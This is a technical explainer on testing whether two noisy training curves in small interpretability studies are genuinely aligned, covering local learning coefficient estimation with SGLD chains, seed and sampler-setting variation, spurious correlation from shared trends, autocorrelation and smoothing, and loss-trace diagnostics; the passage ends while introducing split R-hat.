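# Testing whether two noisy training curves are really aligned: seeds, sampling chains, error bars and estimator settings in small interpretability studies

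## What does it mean to say that two training curves are aligned?

A training curve records a quantity, most often the loss (a measure of the model's error), at successive points in a neural network's training. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, often plot two training curves from the same small model and conclude that one quantity tracks the other because the curves have similar shapes. This conclusion is easy to get wrong, because most quantities drift in some direction during training and some are noisy estimates. It is attractive when one quantity is easy to compute and the other is what people care about, such as the point at which a model stops memorising and starts to generalise.

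Training changes the model's weights in many small steps. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step, and each point on a training curve comes from one checkpoint. A single number, the seed, determines the random choices in a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. "Five seeds" means five independent training runs, no matter how many checkpoints each run has.

Some training curves involve almost no estimation. Computing the test loss twice on the same checkpoint and held-out data gives the same value. The local learning coefficient (LLC), the running example here, measures how complex a trained solution is. It has to be estimated, so repeating the computation can give a different value.

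### The local learning coefficient

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with models in which many different weights produce the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined it through volume. Take weights $w^*$ at a local minimum of the loss. Measure the volume $V(\delta)$ of nearby weights whose loss exceeds the loss at $w^*$ by less than a tolerance $\delta$, and then shrink the tolerance. In the simplest case the volume follows a power law,

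$$V(\delta) \propto \delta^{\lambda} \quad \text{as } \delta \to 0,$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. (The general law has an extra logarithmic factor.)

Two losses, each with two weights, illustrate what the exponent measures. For $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the low-loss region is a disc of area $\pi\delta$, so the LLC is $\lambda = 1$, and halving the tolerance halves the area. For $w_1^2 w_2^4$, $\lambda = 1/4$, and halving the tolerance still leaves about 84% of the area. A lower LLC means a simpler, more degenerate solution, whose weights can change more without raising the loss much. If the data determine all $d$ weights of a model, $\lambda = d/2$.

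Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a network with thousands of weights. The estimator instead draws random weights near the checkpoint, with a preference for low loss, and takes the average of their losses:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta \,\big[\text{average sampled loss} - \text{loss at the checkpoint}\big].$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $\beta$, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly sampling favors low loss. The formula follows from the power law. Suppose the sampler visits weights with probability proportional to $e^{-n\beta L}$, where $L$ is the loss, and the volume of weights with excess loss below $x$ grows as $x^\lambda$. Then the excess loss of a random draw has a density proportional to $x^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta x}$. This is a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/(n\beta)$, so multiplying the mean by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$. With $n\beta = 30$, an average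 excess loss of 0.5 gives an estimate of 15.

The draws come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with noise added. Each sampling run, called a chain, starts at the checkpoint. At each step the sampler moves the weights slightly downhill on a small batch of training data, pulls them back towards the checkpoint with localisation strength $\gamma$, and adds random noise whose size depends on the step size $\epsilon$. The noise drives the loss up, the other two forces hold it down, and after a while the loss levels off. The researcher discards the early part of the chain, the burn-in, and averages the loss over the rest, usually for several chains. The researcher also has to choose the sampler settings, which are the step size, $\gamma$, $n\beta$, batch size, chain length and burn-in.

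Lau and colleagues checked the method at minima of the loss in deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, where theory gives the true LLC, and the estimates agreed well with it. But a checkpoint from the middle of training is usually not at a minimum. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) interprets the estimate as an approximation to the true LLC only near a local minimum. Elsewhere, the sampler may move to weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint and produce a negative estimate, which is impossible for a volume exponent. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, avoid this problem by replacing the loss with the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which makes every checkpoint a minimum by construction. Most LLC training curves use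 the ordinary loss, so many of their points are not guaranteed to approximate a true LLC, and whether such a curve is meaningful has to be tested empirically.

### The 2023 hackathon study

The usual small test-bed for these curves is modular addition, in which the model receives two numbers and must output the remainder of their sum after division by a fixed prime $p$. With $p = 53$ there are 2,809 possible questions. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained on a random 40% of them and tested on the other 60%. In such experiments a model can answer its training questions almost perfectly early on, but fail on the test questions for a long time before improving abruptly. This delayed jump in test accuracy is called grokking. Training accuracy hardly changes during the wait, so it would be useful to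 have a number that moves with the test loss but can be computed from the training data alone.

Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob reported one at a hackathon in Melbourne in October 2023, soon after the LLC estimator appeared. They mostly studied fully trained networks, and found that the estimated LLC of these networks grew linearly with $p$. For the training curve, they took 25 equally spaced checkpoints of one model, estimated the LLC at each from the training data, and compared the estimates with the test loss. The two curves looked alike. Panickssery and Vaintrob repeated the comparison once, with another model and fresh sampling, and judged the result consistent.

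They acknowledged that the checkpoints were not minima, so they restricted the sampler to directions perpendicular to the gradient to keep it from moving downhill. They called the mid-training estimates an ad hoc extension of the method, with no exact theoretical value to compare against. They also said these estimates were much more sensitive to sampler settings than estimates at a stable point, though similar from run to run once the settings were fixed. One reader noted that the test loss rose over the first five checkpoints and then fell sharply, but he could not see where generalisation began in the LLC curve. He thought the falling training loss might explain why the LLC rose.

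The hackathon study was done in a weekend, and better evidence is now available. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) cites the hackathon result and reports a similar one, averaged over 100 seeds, in which the LLC rises to a peak and then declines, while training accuracy stays flat and validation accuracy rises steeply. The earlier study is still a useful example because its whole argument fits in two plots, and a reader can examine exactly what they support.

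A second common test-bed is the toy model of superposition, a very small network that has to represent many sparse features (inputs that are mostly zero) in fewer dimensions. When researchers plot its weights, they see a polygon that gains corners in abrupt steps during training. One run can contain several of these transitions.

### Three claims behind one word

When papers say that one curve "tracks" or "mirrors" another, they can be making at least three different claims, and good evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

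A researcher who calls two training curves aligned may mean that they rise and fall together within a run. Testing this requires comparing their correlation across checkpoints with the correlation between unrelated quantities from the same kind of training, because a shared drift alone can make two curves look alike. Ji and colleagues studied Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters and 154 public checkpoints. For each of its 144 components, they compared two changes from one checkpoint to the next: the change in curvature (how steeply the loss rises when the component's weights move) and the change in causal effect (how much the predictions shift when one removes the component's output). The median partial rank correlation was 0.51, but much of it came from a trend shared by the whole model, so it doesn't reliably show how closely a component's curvature follows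 that component's own effect.

Another kind of claim is about timing, for example that the LLC peaks *when* the model begins to generalise. A correlation over the whole run is nearly irrelevant to this claim, because two curves can fall together from start to finish and still have their sharp turns at different times. This was roughly the reader's complaint about the hackathon plot. To test a claim about timing, one has to fix a rule for dating each event, apply it to every run, and see whether the gap between the two dates is small compared with the spread of the dates from seed to seed. If every run grokked at around epoch 20,000, anything else that regularly happened around then would coincide with grokking, whether or not it was related. The spacing of the checkpoints also limits the precision. Cullen and colleagues saved one every 100 epochs in runs of 100,000 epochs.

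Another claim is that runs with more of X have more of Y. Here each run contributes one pair of numbers, however many checkpoints it has. Lakkapragada trained 500 modular-addition models, kept the 168 that grokked, and plotted the time each took to grok against its change in free energy, a quantity that combines the loss with the LLC. The slope had the sign he expected, but the fitted line explained little of the variation. When he repeated this with 60 toy models of superposition, the sign of the slope depended on how he detected the transitions, and he called that experiment inconclusive. So even with many runs, a claim across runs can fail because the rule for dating events is unreliable.

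Lau and colleagues also compared runs, training ResNet18, an image classifier, at several learning rates. Higher rates went with a lower LLC and higher test accuracy. But the learning rate may be driving both, so this result does not show whether a lower LLC goes with higher test accuracy among runs with the same learning rate.

Neither of the claims about single runs implies the claim about many runs. The LLC and the test loss could fall together in each of twenty runs, even if the run that ended with the lowest LLC had the worst test loss. None of the three claims shows that the match is specific to the LLC, since a cruder quantity such as the weight norm (the overall size of the weights) might match the test loss just as well.

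### Three sources of noise

If a colleague tries to reproduce an LLC curve and gets a different one, she may have run new sampling chains, trained the model with another seed, or chosen different sampler settings.

SGLD is random, so two chains run from the same checkpoint with the same settings give different estimates. Averaging over more or longer chains reduces this scatter, provided the loss trace (the loss plotted at each step of a chain) has levelled off. Training is also random, so a new seed produces a different model, whose whole curve may sit higher or bend earlier. The hackathon's repeat run changed the model and the sampling at the same time. The agreement between the two plots is mildly reassuring about both, but if they had disagreed, nobody could have told whether the model or the sampling was the cause.

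Repeating an estimate with the same settings does not average out the effect of those settings. When Cullen and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and changed only $\gamma$ and the sampler's step size, the final LLC estimate varied by orders of magnitude.

Error bars for one of these sources do not cover the others. Fifty chains on one checkpoint can give a very narrow bar, but it applies only to that checkpoint, in that run, under those settings. The shaded band in the 100-seed plot of Cullen and colleagues shows one standard deviation either side of the mean across seeds. Because each run has its own chains, the band also includes some sampling noise, mixed in with the differences between models. It does not include variation from the sampler settings, which were the same throughout: $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, $n\beta = 30$, $\gamma = 5$, three chains of 600 draws after 100 steps of burn-in.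 The band therefore understates the total uncertainty in the LLC by a very large factor. Lau and colleagues draw 95% confidence intervals over five seeds, which also leave out variation from settings. They re-randomised the initial weights, the training trajectory and the SGLD samples, but kept the settings from one calibration run for every model in a set of experiments.

Both groups rightly say to hold the settings fixed when comparing estimates, but doing so doesn't show whether other reasonable settings would have produced a differently shaped curve or a weaker match. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), for example, correlates two trajectories over training: the change in loss from leaving an example out of the training data, and a quantity estimated with SGLD that should follow it. The correlation varied smoothly with the inverse temperature, $\gamma$ and the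 step size, and the figure in the main text uses the combination that gave the highest value. The paper discloses this, and a smooth dependence is more reassuring than an erratic one. But choosing the best settings from a grid biases the reported agreement upwards, and running more seeds at those settings would not show by how much.

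## Why do unrelated training curves so often correlate?

Suppose a researcher saves 100 checkpoints from one run and finds a correlation of 0.9 between the LLC and the test loss. The usual significance test treats the 100 pairs as independent, which makes any correlation beyond about ±0.20 significant at the 5% level. Training curves badly violate this assumption. Most drift in one direction, each value is close to the one before it, researchers often smooth the curves before plotting, and sometimes the same measurement enters both curves. Any of these can produce a high correlation between two otherwise unrelated quantities.

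### Shared trends

The classic example is in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (Yule, 1926), which compares the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate, using yearly figures from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. If the 46 pairs had been independent and truly uncorrelated, the standard error would have been $1/\sqrt{46}$, or about 0.15, which puts the observed value more than six standard errors from zero. Yule thought the result was a fluke that would disappear in a much longer record, and he wanted to know why the usual standard-error formula was so badly wrong.

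His explanation starts with two identical waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation over a full cycle is zero. But a short stretch of either wave is nearly a straight line, rising or falling, so the correlation there is close to +1 or −1. The same thing happens with any two series that change slowly compared with the length of the record.

Yule then checked this by hand, using random numbers to generate several kinds of unrelated ten-point series and computing 600 correlations for each kind. When the ten values were independent, 4 of the 600 correlations were beyond ±0.8. For random walks, which are running totals of independent random steps, 71 were beyond ±0.8 in the set he trusted most. For running totals whose steps were correlated, so that a rise tended to follow a rise, 349 were beyond ±0.8, and values near ±1 were far more common than values near zero. A loss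 curve is most like this last kind, because a fall between two checkpoints usually comes before another fall.

Even independent random walks often appear related. *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (Granger and Newbold, 1974) simulated 100 pairs of independent 50-point walks and found a significant relationship in 76 of them using the ordinary 5% test. It estimated that the test statistic should exceed about 11, instead of the usual 2, before a relationship is treated as significant. This corresponds to raising the correlation threshold from about 0.28 to about 0.85.

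Granger and Newbold also tried random walks with independent noise added to every point, which resemble noisy LLC estimates of a drifting quantity. The false positive rate was still 64%, so the jitter in an LLC curve gives little protection against false positives, even though it lowers the correlation somewhat. Using each random walk's point-to-point changes instead of its levels reduced the rate to 8%. Granger and Newbold recommended looking at changes as well as levels, though they did not think this would always solve the problem. They cited a regression of British consumption on spending and the money supply that explained 99% of the variation in levels but none of the variation in changes.

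The problem is worse in training than in these simulations. Two random walks are as likely to drift in opposite directions as in the same one, so their correlations average zero over many repeats. In training, the optimiser lowers the loss in every run, and many other quantities also move in a consistent direction. The correlation between two such quantities then has the same sign in run after run, which looks like replication.

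Averaging over seeds does not help either. Two curves that share a straight-line trend, each with independent noise as variable as the trend, correlate at about 0.5 in a single run. Averaging each curve over 100 seeds cuts the noise variance a hundredfold but leaves the trend, so the correlation rises to 0.99 even though the link between the two quantities has not changed. Dean and Dunsmuir (2016), in *Dangers and uses of cross-correlation in analyzing time series*, similarly found in simulations that spurious relationships remain after aggregating several pairs of series, under several different ways of aggregating.

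Using rank correlation, which compares the order of the values and ignores their size, doesn't help either. Two curves that fall at every checkpoint have the same order, so their rank correlation is 1 whatever their shapes. Statisticians have begun to study misleading rank correlations as well, in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026).

Some training curves move in steps, as in the toy model of superposition, and these can also correlate when they are unrelated. Harris, in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated a similar case. He generated the firing rates of ten neurons over 200 trials, building each rate from smooth steps at random times (two per session on average) plus slow noise. He generated a behavioural variable in the same way, independently of the neurons, and used regression to predict it from the firing rates. The prediction was significant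 under the standard test in all 1,000 simulations. A regression has more chances to find a fit with ten signals than with one. In Granger and Newbold's experiments, the false positive rate rose from 76% with one irrelevant random walk to 96% with five. But a researcher who compares the test loss with ten candidate metrics and reports the best match similarly has more chances to find a fit.

Harris also defines "unrelated" for such data: two series are independent if, over many repeats of the experiment, the whole history of one carries no information about the whole history of the other. For training curves, a repeat is a new seed. Two quantities may both fall in every run and still be independent in this sense, as long as a run with an unusual test-loss curve is no more likely than any other to have an unusual LLC curve. Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of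 nonstationary economic time series*, likewise proposes distinguishing between the correlation computed from the data and the population correlation it is supposed to estimate. A valid test therefore usually has to compare runs with one another, because a single run supplies only one pair of histories, however many checkpoints it has.

The best-known recent example is Meijer's (2021) *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, which used public recordings of about 40,000 neurons from 58 mice. Meijer correlated each neuron's firing rate with the price of Bitcoin at the time of the recording, and the correlation was significant for 70.5% of the neurons. For Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, the figure was 68.8%. Meijer points out that the mice had no access to financial data, and The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* calls the study a satirical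 demonstration.

When he replaced the Bitcoin price with random numbers, 4.9% of neurons passed the test, about the 5% expected by chance, so the test itself was working. With the real price, 34.7% of neurons were still significantly correlated after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a much stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. That correction assumes each individual test has the right error rate, and here none did. Removing the slow component of the price greatly reduced the share of neurons that passed.

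### Autocorrelation

Unrelated curves can correlate even without a lasting trend. Late in training, the LLC may fluctuate around a constant level, but if each value resembles the previous one, 100 checkpoints carry less information than 100 independent measurements would. For curves like this, we can calculate how much less.

Take two unrelated series $x$ and $y$ of length $n$, each scaled to have mean zero and variance one. Their correlation is approximately

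$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} x_t y_t.$$

Since the series are unrelated, $r$ averages zero over many repeats. To get its variance, square the sum and take the average of each product. Because $x$ and $y$ are independent, every term splits into an autocorrelation of $x$ times an autocorrelation of $y$. Writing $\rho_k$ and $\gamma_k$ for these autocorrelations at a delay of $k$ points, and counting how often each delay occurs, gives

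$$\operatorname{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho_k\gamma_k\right].$$

For independent observations, the sum is zero and the variance is $1/n$. Autocorrelation therefore multiplies the variance by the bracketed factor, and dividing $n$ by that factor gives the effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$.

The statistician M. S. Bartlett published the simplest case in 1935, as Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, recount. He assumed that each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus fresh noise. If the lag-one autocorrelations (those between neighbouring points) are $a$ and $b$, then $\rho_k = a^k$ and $\gamma_k = b^k$. For a long series the bracket becomes a geometric sum,

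$$1 + 2\left(ab + (ab)^2 + (ab)^3 + \dots\right) = \frac{1+ab}{1-ab},$$

and so

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}.$$

With 100 checkpoints and $a = b = 0.95$, the product $ab$ is 0.9025, and $n_{\text{eff}} = 100 \times 0.0975 / 1.9025$, or about 5. The correlation needed for significance at the 5% level rises from about 0.20 to about 0.88.

| Lag-one autocorrelation of both curves | Effective observations out of 100 | Correlation needed at the 5% level |
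|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.63 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.88 |

Saving checkpoints more often during the same run adds little information, because neighbouring checkpoints are then closer together in training and more alike. With ten times as many checkpoints, $a$ and $b$ would rise from 0.95 to about 0.995 if the autocorrelation decays in the way Bartlett assumed, and the 1,000 checkpoints would still amount to about 5 effective observations. A longer stretch of training at the same level would add information, and so would new seeds.

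Only the product $ab$ matters, so a strongly autocorrelated curve does little harm when the other curve has almost no autocorrelation. Afyouni and colleagues show this with brain scans by correlating the signal from one region of one person's brain with 114 regions of another person's, where no real link could exist. The ordinary test gave 40 false positives, when about 6 would be normal, and their more general version of the correction reduced this to 3. The correction hardly changed the result for one region with virtually no autocorrelation, but it removed the apparent significance of another region with a great deal.

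Bartlett's formula assumes stationary series, whose mean, variance and autocorrelations stay the same over time, and most whole training curves are not stationary. The formula breaks down as $a$ and $b$ approach 1. When both are 0.99, it reduces 100 checkpoints to one effective observation, which is too few to compute a correlation. Granger and Newbold note that a problem appears earlier. A correlation must lie between −1 and 1, so if the formula gives it a variance above one third, its distribution cannot have a single peak at zero. For 100 points, this happens when both autocorrelations exceed about 0.97.

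Random walks are the limiting case, and no effective sample size describes them. *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* (2021) explains that for random walks in continuous time, the distribution of the correlation between two independent paths stays the same however long one observes them. This is because a longer random walk is statistically a stretched copy of a shorter one. *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths: The correlated case* (Douissi, Ernst and Viens, 2025) proves that for one process whose paths keep returning to a fixed level, the measured correlation settles at the true value as the record grows, with roughly normal errors around it. So the effective sample size correction may be reasonable for a plateau late in training, but not for a curve that is still falling.

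A steady trend makes the formula fail in another way. In the earlier example, the two curves share a straight line and have noise with the same variance as that line. The noise keeps their lag-one autocorrelations down to about 0.49, so Bartlett's formula gives about 62 effective observations for 100 checkpoints and a threshold of 0.25. The curves correlate at about 0.5, well above the threshold. The formula assumes that the correlation between points falls quickly as they get further apart, but a trend keeps even distant points related. More fundamentally, the correction only widens the range of chance correlations around zero, whereas the chance correlations between two quantities that fall in every run are not centred on zero.

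Using the full sum over all delays relaxes the assumption about how fast the autocorrelation decays, but it requires estimating every $\rho_k$ and $\gamma_k$ from the curves. Medrano, Kheddar and Ramdani (2024), in *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance*, tested such estimates on simulated series of 500 to 2,000 points. For very smooth series, which need the largest correction, the estimated effective sample size became biased and erratic, partly because accidental correlations at long delays accumulate in the sum. Most LLC curves have far fewer than 500 points.

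### Smoothing

Researchers often plot a moving average because the raw curve is too jagged to read. Averaging creates autocorrelation even where the raw curve had none. Neighbouring points of a 10-point moving average share nine of their ten raw values, and points two apart share eight. If the raw values are white noise, meaning independent random numbers with a constant mean and variance, the smoothed series has autocorrelation $1 - k/10$ at a delay of $k$ points, and zero from ten points onwards.

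Bartlett's shortcut does not apply here, because these autocorrelations fall in a straight line instead of geometrically. But the general sum does. Suppose someone smooths two independent white-noise series of 100 points. Ignoring the small factor $1 - k/n$, the variance inflation is

$$1 + 2\left(0.9^2 + 0.8^2 + 0.7^2 + \dots + 0.1^2\right) = 1 + 2 \times 2.85 = 6.7.$$

The smoothed series therefore have only $100/6.7$, or about 15, effective observations, which raises the 5% threshold for the correlation to about 0.51. Someone who kept using 0.20 would find a "significant" correlation between two smoothed series of pure noise more than 40% of the time.

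The exponential smoothing that many plotting tools offer has a similar effect. If each smoothed point is 90% the previous smoothed point and 10% the new value, white noise becomes the kind of series Bartlett assumed, with $a = 0.9$. Two curves smoothed this way have about 10 effective observations per 100 points. Real training curves usually have some autocorrelation before smoothing, so they end up with even fewer.

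Smoothing also makes two curves with a common trend look more alike, because it removes unrelated fluctuations that might have counted against a match. For example, when Meijer filtered the fast fluctuations out of the cryptocurrency prices, the share of significantly correlated neurons rose somewhat.

Averaging mixes neighbouring points together when the averaging windows overlap. Averaging several sampling chains at one checkpoint reduces the noise in that point without mixing in its neighbours. So does averaging the training loss over all the batches since the previous checkpoint, because no batch enters two points. A researcher can draw the smoothed curve for readers and still compute every statistic from the unsmoothed values.

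### Shared terms

The last cause is a shared measurement, which has nothing to do with time. If two quantities are calculated from the same measurement, any error in it moves both. For example, the generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss, so an accidental rise in the training loss lowers the gap. Comparing free energy with the loss has the same problem, because free energy is calculated partly from the loss.

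The LLC estimate is also a difference, since Lau and colleagues subtract the checkpoint's own loss before multiplying by $n\beta$. Suppose the researcher measures the checkpoint's loss on a few batches and gets a value that is off by $e$. Then

$$\hat\lambda_{\text{measured}} = \hat\lambda_{\text{exact loss}} - n\beta\, e.$$

With $n\beta = 30$, subtracting a loss that is 0.01 too high lowers the LLC estimate by 0.3. The same error has a larger effect when $n\beta$ is larger. Theory recommends $\beta = 1/\log n$, which would put $n\beta$ near 8,700 for the 100,000 training examples in some of Lau and colleagues' tests. An error of 0.0001 in the loss would then shift the estimate by almost 0.9. More sampling does not remove the error, because a long chain averages out the noise in the sampled losses but does not change $e$ in the subtracted loss.

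If the researcher plots the LLC against the training loss from the same batches, the comparison is partly circular, because the loss contains $+e$ and the LLC contains $-30e$. Suppose neither quantity is really changing, and the error in the loss has a standard deviation of 0.01. This error adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the LLC. If the sampler adds independent noise that also has a standard deviation of 0.3, the two curves will correlate at about −0.7 purely because they share batches. A researcher who expected the LLC to rise as the training loss fell would take this correlation as confirmation.

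Corrections for autocorrelation do not catch shared batch errors, since these can be independent from one checkpoint to the next. Taking differences between checkpoints helps against trends but can make this problem worse, because it removes the slow changes and leaves the shared error as a larger part of what remains.

The hackathon study compared the LLC with the test loss, which is computed on different questions, so this kind of batch error could not have directly produced the match. The reader who suspected that the falling training loss was driving up the LLC raised a different problem, which can occur even without measurement error. If the checkpoint's loss really falls by 0.1 and the average sampled loss stays the same, an estimator with $n\beta = 30$ rises by 3, and the LLC curve is mostly the training loss turned upside down. Normally the sampled loss falls too, because the chain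 starts from the same checkpoint, and only plotting the two terms separately shows how much of the change came from each.

The measurement error, at least, is easy to remove in small models. The researcher can evaluate a modular-addition training set of about 1,100 examples in full at every checkpoint, which makes $e$ zero. In larger models, the researcher can compute the training-loss curve from batches not used to estimate the LLC. Ji and colleagues replace the loss with a divergence that is exactly zero at the checkpoint, which avoids the noisy subtraction.

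## How many sampling chains does an estimate need, and what do loss traces reveal?

Each point on an LLC curve comes from averaging the loss over hundreds or thousands of random sampling steps. The loss traces usually show whether the sampling worked, which a plot of the finished curve doesn't, so it makes sense to check them before comparing the curve with the test loss or anything else.

### One estimate, step by step

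The sampler starts at the checkpoint's weights $w^*$ and applies the same update again and again. In the form that Lau and colleagues use, each step changes the weights $w$ by

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big[\,n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w) + \gamma\,(w-w^*)\Big] + \sqrt{\epsilon}\;\eta .$$

The first term moves the weights to reduce the loss on a small batch, the second pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the third adds noise, where $\eta$ contains a fresh standard normal number for every weight.

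A loss with one weight shows how these terms combine. Take $L = hw^2/2$, where $h$ is the curvature, put the checkpoint at $w^* = 0$, and ignore the randomness of the batches. Each step multiplies the weight by $1-a$ and adds noise, with

$$a = \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(n\beta h + \gamma).$$

After $t$ steps, the average loss has covered a share $1-(1-a)^{2t}$ of the way to its final plateau. On the plateau, the LLC estimate averages

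$$\frac12 \cdot \frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{1-a/2}.$$

The true LLC here is 1/2. The middle factor comes from the localisation and lowers the estimate, while the last factor comes from the finite step size and raises it. The chain diverges once $a$ reaches 2.

The table below uses the settings from Cullen and colleagues' 100-seed plot ($\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, $n\beta = 30$, $\gamma = 5$) and assumes plain SGLD.

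| Curvature $h$ | Share of the plateau reached after 100 steps | Error from the finite step size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | +0.1% |
| 10 | 95% | +0.8% |
| 100 | 100% | +8% |
| 1,000 | 100% | +300% |

A network has thousands of directions with very different curvatures, so one step size can be too small for some and too large for others. Nobody can tell from the settings alone whether 100 burn-in steps are enough, because that depends on the curvatures at the checkpoint.

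Lau and colleagues save time by calculating the average loss after burn-in from the batch losses that the sampler already computes for its gradients. In their experiments on deep linear networks and image classifiers, they discard the first 90% of each chain. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) uses the same proportion for one of its models, with 1,800 steps of burn-in and 200 draws. Saving the value from each chain as well as the mean is useful because the spread between chains is the most direct measure of the sampling error.

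### Reading a loss trace

In a healthy trace, the loss rises from its starting value, levels off, and then fluctuates around a stable mean that is the same for all chains. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* rejects any settings whose traces have large spikes, fail to level off, show significant autocorrelation, or settle at different values in different chains.

If the loss trace is still rising when the averaging begins, the estimate is too low. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a significant underestimate. A longer burn-in fixes this, as does a larger step size if the sampler stays stable. The size of the error depends on the curvature. In the one-weight example, the loss at step 100 would give an estimate of about 0.13 when the curvature is 1 and about 0.47 when it is 10, although the true LLC is 0.5 in both cases. So if a network's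 curvature grows during training, chains with too short a burn-in can produce a rising LLC curve even when the LLC is constant.

A loss trace that stays at its starting value gives an estimate near zero. Cullen and colleagues note that this happens when the step size is so small that the chain freezes. A near-zero estimate can also be correct. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) report an estimate of 0.000, with no spread between chains, for one very degenerate arrangement of the weights, and prove that a similar arrangement in a smaller model has an LLC of exactly zero. Measuring how far the weights moved can distinguish the two cases, because weights in a flat region move away from the checkpoint without raising the loss, while those in a frozen chain hardly move.

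Large spikes in the loss, or a loss that grows without limit, mean the step size is too big for the steepest directions. The estimate is then too high or comes out as "not a number". Lau and colleagues recommend lowering the step size gradually and lengthening the chain to compensate.

Sometimes a loss trace levels off and then suddenly falls, because the chain has escaped to a region with lower loss. Chen and colleagues show an example, and their theory can be used to work out how an escape affects the estimate. In their toy model of superposition with six features, the weights can form a regular pentagon with a loss of 0.0687 and an LLC of 7. A variant with a positive bias on the feature that the pentagon leaves out has a loss of 0.0618 and an LLC of 8.5. A hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and the same LLC as the variant.

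Suppose a chain starts at the pentagon and escapes during burn-in. With 5,000 training examples and the standard temperature, $n\beta$ is about 587. If the chain goes to the hexagon, the estimate is

$$8.5 - 587\times(0.0687-0.0482) \approx -3.6,$$

which is obviously wrong. If it goes to the pentagon's variant, the same calculation gives about 4.4. That is also wrong, since the true value at the starting point is 7, but nothing about the number looks suspicious. A researcher who only checks for negative estimates will miss it.

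A smaller step size, a shorter chain or a larger $\gamma$ makes escapes less likely, but each has a drawback. Lau and colleagues point out that small steps and short chains may explore too little, and that a large $\gamma$ can dominate the gradient, so that the estimate no longer reflects the shape of the loss. They suggest keeping $\gamma$ between 1 and 10. If every chain drifts below the starting loss from its first steps, the more likely explanation is that the checkpoint was not at a minimum, which tuning can hide but not fix.

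When the loss traces of different chains level off at different values, the chains are probably sampling different regions, or moving between regions too slowly for one chain to visit them all. The average then depends on how many chains happened to end up in each region, and it does not describe the neighbourhood of the checkpoint. Longer chains help if the regions all belong to that neighbourhood, but smaller steps are better if some chains have left it.

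Settings that work at one checkpoint may fail at another. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* therefore inspects the traces at every checkpoint after choosing promising settings. With 100 checkpoints and 4 chains each, there are 400 traces, so it helps to use numerical measures to find the ones that most need inspection.

### Numerical checks

The simplest measure of sampling noise is the standard deviation of the estimates from separate chains. Dividing it by the square root of the number of chains gives the standard error of their mean. This works even when the draws within a chain depend strongly on one another, because separate chains use separate random numbers.

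The draws within a single chain are autocorrelated, just as neighbouring checkpoints are. If $\rho_k$ is the autocorrelation of the loss trace at a delay of $k$ steps, a long chain of $T$ draws has an effective sample size of

$$T_{\text{eff}} = \frac{T}{1+2\sum_{k\ge1}\rho_k}.$$

In the one-weight example, the loss has autocorrelation $(1-a)^{2k}$ at lag $k$. With the settings in the table, 600 draws are equivalent to about 9 independent ones when the curvature is 10, and to about one when it is 1. Burn-in and autocorrelation have the same cause here, so a chain that is slow to reach its plateau is also slow to produce a nearly independent draw once there.

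The loss on a random batch jumps from step to step, so a trace may look like pure noise while its underlying level drifts slowly. Suppose half the variance of a 600-draw trace is batch noise, and the other half is a slow component with a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.97. The whole trace then has a lag-one autocorrelation of about 0.49. The shortcut $T(1-\rho_1)/(1+\rho_1)$ gives about 208 effective draws, but the full sum over lags gives only 18. It is safer to compute the trace on a fixed set of examples, or to average it over blocks of steps before looking for drift.

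Batch noise alone averages out quickly because it is nearly independent from one step to the next. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) runs its diagnostics on the two-weight loss $u^2v^2$, whose true LLC is 1/2. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to each loss evaluation and uses an inverse-temperature scale of 10,000. In the usual estimator, one such evaluation would be off by about 20 LLC units. The chains have 100,000 steps with 30% burn-in, and averaging the remaining 70,000 evaluations would reduce this error to about 0.08. The paper treats chain length as a consistency control, which suggests doubling the length and checking whether the estimate changes.

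Statisticians often use split R-hat to check whether chains agree. Cut each chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains of length $N$. Let $W$ be the average variance within a half and $V$ the variance of the halves' means. Then

$$\hat R = \sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N}+\frac{V}{W}}.$$

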